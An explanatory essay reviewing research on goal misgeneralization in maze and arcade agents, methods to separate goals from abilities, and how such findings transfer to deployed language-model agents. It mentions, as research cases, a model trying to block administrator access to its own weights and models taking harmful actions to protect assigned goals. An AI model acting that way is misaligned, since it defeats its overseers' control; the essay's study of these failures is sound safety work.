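# How far toy navigation results generalize to goal pursuit in deployed agents

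## Toy navigation, deployed agents and the problem of transfer

In a toy navigation experiment, researchers put an AI agent in a small artificial world, usually a maze or a grid, and infer from its movements what goal it pursues. The world is a toy because the experimenter knows every position, possible move and reward in it. Deployed agents are AI models, today mostly language models with tools, that carry out real tasks for users under different conditions. They write software, browse the web and answer mail, and can work on one task for hours. Researchers have drawn conclusions about deployed agents from toy experiments. The problem of transfer is whether a finding from those experiments also holds, in some stated respect, for deployed agents.

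### A mouse, a grid and a piece of cheese

The standard toy environment is the grid world, a square board of cells that are each either open or a wall. The agent occupies one cell and can move up, down, left or right, but if it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is. One cell carries a reward, a number added to the agent's score. An episode is one run, from the starting cell until the agent reaches the reward or runs out of moves. The agent's policy is the rule that picks a move in each cell. It usually gives each move a probability, so the agent might go up nine times in ten from a particular cell. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write this setup as (S, A, T, r, γ), which stand for the cells, the moves, the rule for where each move leads, the reward, and a discount that makes a late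 reward worth less than an early one.

In an invented example, an agent drawn as a mouse starts at the centre, (3,3), of a five-by-five grid numbered from the lower left. A piece of cheese is in the upper right corner, (5,5), in every episode, but the walls change each time, so the mouse can't rely on a memorised sequence of moves. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each move taken, and everything else earns 0. A four-move route is worth 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and an eight-move detour is worth 0.9⁸, about 0.43. At first the mouse wanders. Whenever an episode earns a high reward, the learning algorithm raises the probability of the moves that led there, and after some thousands of episodes the mouse takes the shortest open route nearly every time.

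It is tempting to say at this point that the mouse seeks cheese. But "seeks the upper right corner" fits the record exactly as well. Written as reward functions, the two candidates are:

R_cheese(s) = 1 if cell s holds the cheese, and 0 otherwise

R_corner(s) = 1 if cell s is (5,5), and 0 otherwise

Since the cheese never leaves (5,5) in training, the two functions give the same reward for every cell in every episode. Each run is therefore equally probable under both functions, and an observer who starts undecided would still be undecided after a million runs. The learning algorithm uses the same rewards, so it can't distinguish the functions either. Which function the trained mouse ends up fitting depends on which pattern the network and the training method pick up more readily.

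One test is to move the cheese to (1,1), in the lower left, and run the mouse with learning switched off. A cheese-seeking policy heads down and left and a corner-seeking policy heads up and right, so a few moves are usually enough to tell them apart. If the mouse wanders or gets stuck, it has lost the ability to find its way, which is a different failure. The new position also matters. If the cheese were at (4,5), right beside the old corner, a corner-seeking mouse would often run over it by accident, and the experimenter would record a success.

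Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran a version of this test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and their mouse went to the corner. They call this failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent that received the right reward in training competently pursues the wrong outcome in a new situation. The corner is a proxy goal, an outcome that coincided with the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. The reward in the example was correctly given for reaching the cheese, so it needs no correction, but the training lacked variety in where the cheese was placed.

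### What the word "goal" commits anyone to

Here, a goal is an outcome that an agent's actions tend to bring about even when circumstances change. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) says that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps predict how it tends to behave. Saying that the mouse seeks the corner therefore predicts where the mouse will end up after someone rearranges the board, without assuming that it wants or feels anything.

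Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that even this modest usage goes too far. The mouse may be pursuing this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it might not go if it could only eat the cheese later. Each added condition makes a new candidate goal. They compare the mouse to a language model that tries to block administrator access to its own weights on a server, where the ambiguities multiply. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that researchers instead measure how well a formal model fits the system.

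The point about fineness of description seems right, and it limits what an experimenter may claim, but the experiment is still useful. Moving the cheese to (1,1) does separate the cheese from the corner, even if finer questions stay open. Experimenters should therefore name the rival goals they are comparing. A test can support the claim that the mouse seeks the corner rather than the cheese, but no finite set of trials can establish the unqualified claim that the mouse's goal is the corner.

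Goal-directedness is a matter of degree. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". In the paper's example, a model can measure the heights of toy blocks only roughly, so a good estimate takes several measurements. Most models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower. They could estimate heights but lacked some of the propensity to use that capability when building the tower.

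### How a language-model agent is built and gets its goal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build such a system in stages. They first collect and clean a very large amount of text and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by training it to imitate chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, the same broad method that trained the mouse. Some rewards at this stage reflect human preferences, and others come from automatic checks on answers in mathematics or code. Finally, the developers add scaffolding, software that gives the model memory, a browser, a computer to operate, and a loop in which to plan, act and look at the result. The user supplies the task, usually in ordinary words.

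*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists thirty products on the market as agents. To qualify, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, make changes on a computer as well as converse, and handle underspecified instructions.

Deployed agents' tasks are long compared with a maze. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a task by the time a human expert would need for it. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a leading model of early 2026 succeeded about half the time at software tasks of roughly 12 hours, with an uncertainty range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those figures are already old, since METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according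 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at work a program can check. This matters for the comparison with the mouse because a program can check all of the mouse's successes.

The mouse got its goal from reward alone and had no way to receive instructions. A deployed agent told to "repair the login page" will try to do so, even though it was never rewarded for repairing that page. Being able to tell an agent its goal may seem to solve the cheese problem.

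A deployed agent's goals come from its training as well as its instructions. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) trace an agent's goals to six sources: training data, rewards for good conduct, rewards for checkable answers, the developer's or provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the agent's surroundings. They add that all six are vague and full of conflicts.

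Researchers now build such conflicts on purpose. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs a system message with a user message, each telling the model to process the other's text, so the model cannot treat both as instructions. Small language models often failed to carry out the system message exactly. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), the model's instructions give it a goal that it can keep only by doing something harmful. The researchers vary the presentation from a few lines of text to a simulated mailbox, because the presentation might affect what the model does.

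The mixture shows up even in a grid. Arghal and colleagues gave a language model a text map and told it to reach the goal square. Some maps also contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The obvious explanation is that the model was trained on human writing, where keys generally open something, but the experiment did not test this.

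The corner-seeking mouse is evidence about what goals a network can learn from reward. But experiments on agents that take no instructions cannot show how well such learned goals would survive a clear instruction to the contrary. The instruction might override a proxy goal, or the proxy goal might govern how the agent interprets the instruction.

### Measuring the right thing, and finding it elsewhere

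Construct validity, a term from measurement theory, is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of an extraversion questionnaire, which measures something else if high scores do not go with extraverted behaviour in the real world. In the invented maze, a trial with the cheese in its usual corner lacks construct validity as a test of cheese-seeking, because a mouse that seeks the corner passes it every time.

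AI testing has a poor record here. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the review found that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and a little under half gave no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

External validity is whether a finding holds for agents, tasks and settings other than those studied. The moved-cheese trial could be a flawless test of this mouse and still provide no evidence about behavior on a larger board, in a different network or in a coding agent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of worrying properties in AI systems, including goal misgeneralization, and none reached high external validity.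 Its overall grade for loss of control was "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger.

### Why researchers use toys, and what rides on transfer

Mazes are still useful to study, partly because the right answer is known. A standard search algorithm finds the shortest route, so researchers can check whether each move is the best one. Arghal and colleagues let their agent see the whole board for this reason, and also to keep memory and exploration from affecting the result. Language models do badly when they see only part of a grid, and it is then hard to tell whether they are pursuing the goal weakly or navigating poorly.

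Toy experiments are also easy to repeat. The main test in the same study covered 300 random grids with ten runs on each, whereas nobody could run 3,000 comparable weeks of office work. The experimenter also has full control of the environment and can move one piece of cheese without changing anything else. Langosco and colleagues could list every goal of the form "reach this square" and calculate how well each explained a path. They concede that this calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large and complex environments like those where deployed agents operate.

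If maze results do not transfer but people assume they do, regulators and developers may spend their effort on a quirk of small networks in small mazes. False reassurance is probably the worse error, as when someone gives an agent access to the company's email because it passed a simple test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real use.

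It is also a mistake to dismiss a result because it came from a toy environment. An agent that loses its abilities in a new setting causes accidents, but Langosco and colleagues point out that one that keeps its abilities and pursues the wrong outcome can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad results. Better evidence is also scarce. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products they examined, and Uuk and colleagues add that responsible research may be unable to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. People will therefore draw some inferences from artificial settings to real ones, and the useful question is how to draw them well.

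The first step is to establish what the toy agents learned in the maze, separating their goals from their abilities. The next is to state exactly what is supposed to transfer to deployed agents and list the differences between the two settings that could prevent it. After that comes a review of how well laboratory results in other fields have held up outside the laboratory. The last steps are to test across more environments, compare the prediction with behaviour in deployment, and grade whatever claim is left.

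## Establish what maze-trained agents learned to pursue

The mouse that ran to the empty corner was one of four cases in a 2022 study by Langosco and colleagues, the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally in agents trained by reward. All four came from Procgen, a set of simple arcade games that generate new layouts automatically. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. Each trained on 100,000 layouts, and the researchers then changed something about the objects in the game.

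### A coin, a corner and too many keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging as well as before.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares helped more. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found another simple fix. If the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent later collected coins placed anywhere. The 100,000 layouts already varied a lot, but not in the position of the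 coin.

Running past the coin fits at least two goals, moving right and reaching the end wall. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The training method uses an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor kept moving right, but the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. Anyone using the critic's estimates to work out where the agent was heading would have got it wrong.

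In the second maze experiment, the mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This was a failure if the designer wanted the mouse to pursue lines, but training had not favoured lines over yellow things.

The keys-and-chests game rewards the agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. The agent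 had learned to pursue a proxy, collecting keys, that was a means to the intended goal of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned this proxy partly because success at collecting keys comes more often than success at opening chests.

In the basic version of the corner experiment, the cheese was always in the corner during training. The researchers also trained mice with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger region around the corner. Those mice were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested a mouse trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner, the mouse reached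 the cheese 71.4% of the time.

The mouse did both, depending partly on the maze. Mini and colleagues correctly predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time from three distances, including how far the cheese lay from the fork. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the distances improve prediction but leave much of the behavior unexplained. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even for routes of the same length, which suggests that seeing the cheese nearby prompted the mouse to approach it.

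The researchers also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked where the cheese was. Copying those channels' values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the mouse's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing a single value out of 32,768 could send the mouse towards an empty part of the maze, though not to every part. This is better evidence for a cheese goal than movements alone, because the researchers altered the suspected cause and the mouse's behaviour changed too. It also shows that "the mouse learned to seek the corner" is too crude a summary for any mouse whose training had some variety.

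### Following the wrong partner

Langosco and colleagues modified their games to produce the failure, but one of the cases Shah and colleagues describe turned up in an agent that a DeepMind team had built to study how agents learn from one another. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for visiting the right next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert partner often showed it the way, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

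The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, losing reward at each stop, and did far worse than a policy that moves at random. The agent could observe its losses, so it had the information it needed to change course. For comparison, the researchers also turned the agent's view of the world upside down. The agent got stuck, which they classify as a failure of ability.

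Their definition of goal misgeneralization is stricter than the maze study's, since it requires the agent to have the abilities that the intended goal calls for. The partner case may not quite meet this requirement. They credit the agent with getting around the terrain and imitating another agent, but not with discovering the right order by trial and error. Training also included a side task of predicting the partner's location, which may have made the partner unusually prominent to the network. The agent had plainly learned to follow, but it is less clear that it could have done much else.

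The researchers designed most of their other examples. In Monster Gridworld, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters that chase it. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes long after it had destroyed the monsters. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. In Tree Gridworld, an agent that never stops learning gets reward for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees, and only later learned to leave some standing.

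The team had to adjust the environments to get these examples. As the team remember it, the agent in Monster Gridworld at first learned to run away and didn't bother with shields, so they made the monsters faster. Early versions also produced agents that wandered too aimlessly to seem to have a goal. Tree Gridworld also had shields at first, and the agents learned almost nothing until the team removed them. Many other ideas never became good enough to publish, though the team gave no count. One was that a language model trained to summarise news might make up facts when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but overall its behaviour seemed odd rather than like competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

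A collection that includes only cases where a failure occurred can show that it happens but not how often, which limits what we can infer about other agents. Shah and colleagues concede that many of their examples provide little evidence of how likely the failure is in practice. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) present the partner case as one they did not design and ask for follow-up work on how likely such failures are in practice.

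### How rare the telling situations can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied how training goes wrong when the situations that separate the true goal from the proxy goal are rare but present. In the paper, a level is one complete layout of walls, starting point and objects. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin C, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible score on the true goal.

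In the invented five-by-five grid, any level with the cheese at (5,5) is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is at (1,1), four moves from the start, the best possible score is 0.66, while a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there scores 0, so the level is distinguishing by any margin below 0.66. A level with the cheese at (4,5) is also distinguishing, even though a corner-seeking mouse may run over the cheese by accident, because one corner-seeking policy that misses the cheese is enough.

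Ordinary training tries to maximise the average score over the levels it draws, but in practice it falls a little short. Here ε is that shortfall, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, β is their share in deployment, and all scores lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, some policy scores within ε of the best in training but still pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where it scores more than βC below the best.

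Suppose the cheese is at (1,1) in one training level out of a hundred and at (5,5) in the rest. A corner-seeking mouse that ignores the cheese loses 0.01 × 0.66 on average, which is less than 0.007, so training that ends within 0.01 of the best score could still produce this policy. If the cheese is then at (1,1) in nine levels out of ten, the same policy loses 0.59 on average. The theorem establishes only that training can produce such a policy, not how likely it is to do so.

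The proposed remedy is to train against regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the policy's own score:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the policy, θ is the level, V is the expected score, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary picks levels where the gap is large, and the agent learns to minimize the largest gap, which is why the objective is called minimax regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can create a large gap by moving the cheese away from the corner, and it will keep doing so until the mouse goes for the cheese.

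By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best score under every possible mix of levels. Because the policy can observe which level it is in, a perfect policy would have no regret on any level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has at most ε of regret on any mix, including the one in deployment.

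That strong guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. Every level the agent meets in deployment must belong to the set from which the adversary chooses, and the reward must be correct in all of them. If the cheese is in the corner in every level of the set, the guarantee doesn't cover levels where the cheese is elsewhere.

The experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from a proxy, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In the first world, cheese usually sat in a corner. In the second, it usually sat on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training failed in the corner and keys worlds until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, but about 1% was enough in the dish world. Together with the 2% figure for the coin in CoinRun, these results show that there is no standard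 threshold. A study in which rare counterexamples fixed the problem therefore doesn't show that they would do so in another environment.

Regret-based training did better in most cases. With the cheese in the corner, every version Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried was robust when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The adversary in these methods stores high-regret levels and replays them, so rare levels become common in training. The most flexible version also edits stored levels to make similar ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level, calculated by a search algorithm, it was robust in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

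Without that calculation, the method has to estimate the best possible score from the highest score the agent has ever reached. In the keys world, the most flexible adversary then did worse than ordinary training. Because chests were scarce, the agent rarely reached a high score, so levels where it was performing poorly looked like levels where no better score was possible. When training contained no levels where the two goals called for different behavior, the method helped only if its random edits could create some.

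### Predicting goals from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether knowing only what an agent was trained on is enough to predict what it will pursue. Their agents move through eight-by-eight mazes towards an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and copies of those twelve then trained on a second object, which gave 96 more. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, a second object with no effect on reward, for a total of 298.

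The researchers tested each agent on every pair of objects from a set of 24, which included colours and shapes that no agent had trained to reach. This gave 276 test environments, with 100 episodes in each. They recorded which object the agent reached first, if either. Training had not required these choices to be consistent, so an agent could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

The choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores determines the probability of choosing one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted the preferred object in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how well some of an agent's choices predict its other choices, and it doesn't take training history into account.

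Their method for predicting from history alone, latent policy gradients, simulates training with a few numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million. The model represents each object as a list φ, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. It also has a list of weights w and a saliency matrix S, which sets how fast each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature carries over to others. An object's value is v = φ · Sw, and the modelled probability that the agent goes to it, when the choice is between that object and nothing, is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).

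Simulated training on a goal pushes its value up until it reaches a target, 1/τ, where τ is a constant fitted to the data. If training runs to completion without a distractor, the new weights follow in one step:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The bracket contains the target minus the goal's current value, divided by the squared length of the direction in which the weights can move. Training projects w along the direction Sᵀφ onto the flat surface formed by all weights that give the goal its target value. A second stage starts where the first ended and moves to another surface, so the result depends on the starting point.

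An invented example with three features, red, cross and black, shows what this implies. S is the identity matrix, so all features learn equally fast and an update to one doesn't change the others. The target is 4, and all weights start at zero. The first object is a red cross, (1, 1, 0). Its value is 0, so the shortfall is 4. Dividing that by the squared length, 2, gives each of its two features a gain of 2. The next object is a black cross, (0, 1, 1). Its value is already 2 because of the weight on cross, so the shortfall is 2 and each of its features gains only 1.

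| Training | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Red keeps its value of 2 although the second stage never rewarded it. Black ends at 1, half of what fresh training would have given it, because the cross already accounted for part of the reward. A red cross is now worth 5 and a black cross 4, so the agent values the old goal more than the new one. Offered both immediately after training on the black cross, this simulated agent would choose the red one about 73% of the time.

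The real agents showed the same patterns. Features from the first goal kept much of their value after the second stage, and a feature that both goals shared grew stronger. New features that appeared alongside a shared one gained much less value than they otherwise would have. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking", and Brown and Young note that their model resembles a standard theory of conditioning.

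With one set of 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents, the model used training history to identify the preferred object 87.71% of the time when "neither" counted as a possible outcome, and 79.03% when only the choice between the two objects counted. The second figure is more comparable to the 89.73% accuracy of predictions based on an agent's other choices, so predictions from training history appear to be about ten points less accurate. Both history figures come from the data used to fit the constants, but the model's error rose only slightly on training histories it had not been fitted to. Constants fitted only to agents with one training stage also gave useful predictions for agents with two.

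A version of the model that used only the last stage did clearly worse, scoring 71.69% on the choice between two objects. A version given both goals but not their order scored 78.58%, almost as well as the full model. The history therefore contributes mainly by listing what the agent has been rewarded for. The order matters when the goals share a feature, but its overall effect is small.

### Colour, shape and the luck of the seed

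The dependence on training history looks like the more general result. Behaviour depended on the coin's position during training in CoinRun and on the length of training episodes in Monster Gridworld, and training history also mattered in the two-stage mazes. These results span more than one training algorithm. But Brown and Young used one kind of network, one algorithm and one kind of task, with at most two training stages, and they list all of these as limits. Their model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit much else. Language models have a much longer training history before reward training begins, and none of these maze experiments tests how that affects persistence.

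Their finding that shape outweighs colour seems specific to their setup. The mouse that learned to reach a yellow line had followed colour instead. Even in the new study, the fitted constants put about two thirds of the value on shape after training on a red cross, but slightly more than half on colour after training on a red diamond. The cross was the easiest feature to learn, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the hardest. Brown and Young attribute the greater weight on shape to a known bias in convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used.

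Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the preference for the yellow gem by how agents detect colour. They trained more than 1,000 agents to find a yellow line in a simplified maze. Digital images store colour in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. When the test paired the yellow gem with a red line, most agents chose the gem. When the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem, although their training had differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and its sequence of levels.

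The most likely explanation is that agents relying on the green channel recognised the green line and agents relying on the red channel did not. This fits most of the data, but not all of it. The original test was also uneven, because shrinking the screen image for the network made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. The apparent preference for colour over shape depended partly on which channel a network happened to use.

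This also matters for the two-stage mazes, where each agent had a single seed. Brown and Young reply that their many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. That is reasonable for averages across agents, but not for conclusions about any one agent. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 mice on the same task, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. They add that repeating such an exercise with a frontier AI model would be infeasible. A preference that researchers find in such a model might disappear if its developer retrained it with a different seed.

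## Separate the goal from the ability to reach it

An agent that misses its target does not necessarily have a different goal. A mouse may fail to reach the cheese because it cannot find its way around the walls, because it is wrong about where the cheese is, or because it is heading for something else. Only the last reason involves a different goal. The distinction was fairly easy to draw for the mouse that ran to the empty corner, because it navigated as well as before. It is harder to draw for language models, because their skill varies from grid to grid and they can misread the text map they work from.

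Arghal and colleagues designed their study around this difficulty. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, fully visible grids from 7×7 to 15×15 cells. The grids had six wall densities, from open floor to a maze with no loops. The researchers counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest route.

On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were right, and on the largest, 78.7%. It made no wrong moves on open floor, but only 66.6% of its moves were right in the densest mazes. Limited skill would produce this pattern, whereas there is no obvious reason why a rival goal would grow stronger with more walls. The scores may understate the model's ability, since the researchers used its "low" reasoning setting. They did so because the model otherwise did not finish reasoning on large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads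 and writes).

Arghal and colleagues also reflected the grids, rotated them, transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes affects the length of the shortest route, so a model that is good at the task should do equally well on both versions. Across 300 pairs of grids, no measure differed significantly. They conclude that the layout's incidental features don't drive the behaviour. But this test could miss a bias like the corner-seeking mouse's. If the original grids already place starts and goals at random, a preference for moving right would help on some grids and hurt on others, both before and after a rotation, so the average would hardly change. Counting the wrong moves in each direction would be a more sensitive check.

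### A key with no door

The experiments with keys come closer to a finding about goals. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, so it had the skill to use a key. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, as described earlier, but 75% of the model's wrong moves were toward it. A lack of skill alone would not explain why the errors favored the key. The effect was small, though, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs and fewer than 3% of its moves were wrong.

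In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without the key. An agent with no preference would take each route about half the time. Some of the model's preference may have been for the route itself, but the published results do not report how often it took that route without the key.

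The pull may come from associations the model learned in training, or, more simply, the model may have followed one of its instructions too broadly. The instructions for these grids explained how keys work and included a line, marked as important, stating that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. Replacing the key with a meaningless symbol, or stating that it opens nothing, would help separate the two explanations.

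### Reading the model's map

A wrong move might also be sensible given an inaccurate internal map. To test this, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers separate from the model. The probe received some of the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every cell produced a decoded map.

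The best probe, a small neural network, identified roughly 70 to 75% of cells correctly, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe. The neural network found the goal cell 83 to 99% of the time, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal and often missed walls. Its single best guess for the location of the goal or the agent was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

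The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. In a hypothetical case, the agent is at (3,3) and the goal is at (5,3), directly to its right, but the decoded map puts the goal at (4,4). The agent moves up. That move is wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map, so the agent seems to have misread the grid rather than pursued a different goal. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in nearly open grids.

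Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. Some probably did, but 57.9% is not a reliable estimate of that share. In the invented case, one of the agent's three possible wrong moves was right on the decoded map, so an agent choosing among them at random would appear to have misread the grid a third of the time. The study gives no such baseline for the real grids.

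On the 15×15 grids, 61.1% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means that about 13% of all moves were right only on the decoded map and about 13% were right only on the real grid. On the 7×7 grids, the shares were about 1% and 9% respectively. The decoded map was therefore no better than the real grid at predicting the model's moves, and the model must have been using information that the probe missed.

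The researchers tried to allow for the blur in the decoded maps by accepting any move that was right for one of several likely positions of the agent and the goal. More of the model's moves then fitted the decoded maps than fitted the real grid. Some of that improvement is automatic, because considering more positions makes more moves acceptable.

Other probes tested whether the activations encoded plans. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. Before reasoning, a probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of runs, compared with about 0.1% for guessing, so the activations already contained a little information about later moves.

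A network can contain information that it doesn't use. To test whether the model used the information found in it, the researchers moved the agent or the goal in a 7×7 grid so that the best moves changed, then copied activations from one version into a run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers together always changed it, but that is close to giving the model the other grid. The evidence that the maze-trained mouse uses such information is stronger, because Mini and colleagues changed its route by altering a few channels that tracked the cheese.

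### Scoring an agent against its own abilities

Everitt and colleagues separate goals from abilities without looking inside the model. They first test the abilities that a task requires, then compare the model's performance on the whole task with what those abilities would allow. Their measure of goal-directedness is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_πc] − E[R_π₀])

R is the total reward on the task and E is its average. The agent's own policy is π, and π₀ is a policy that picks actions at random. The maximum is over all policies πc with the agent's level of ability, c. A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers misjudged the agent's abilities.

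Suppose two models must each build the tallest tower they can from two of four blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and choosing perfectly gives 17 cm. Model A is good at measuring blocks and could average 16.8 cm, but it measures carelessly and averages 15.9 cm. Model B is bad at measuring and averages 15.6 cm, which is the best it can do.

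| | Random choice | Full use of abilities | Actual result | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 cm | 16.8 cm | 15.9 cm | 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5 |
| Model B | 15 cm | 15.6 cm | 15.6 cm | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 |

Model A builds taller towers, but Model B is more goal-directed.

Nobody can observe the "full use" figure directly, so Everitt and colleagues simulate it. They record the errors a model makes when its only task is to estimate a block's height. They then add errors drawn from that record to the true heights of a set of blocks, pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and note the true height of a tower built from them. They repeat this 10,000 times and average the tower heights.

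They tested eight models available in early 2025. The poor height estimates during tower-building often came from taking too few measurements. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before continuing. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about them. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers say establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

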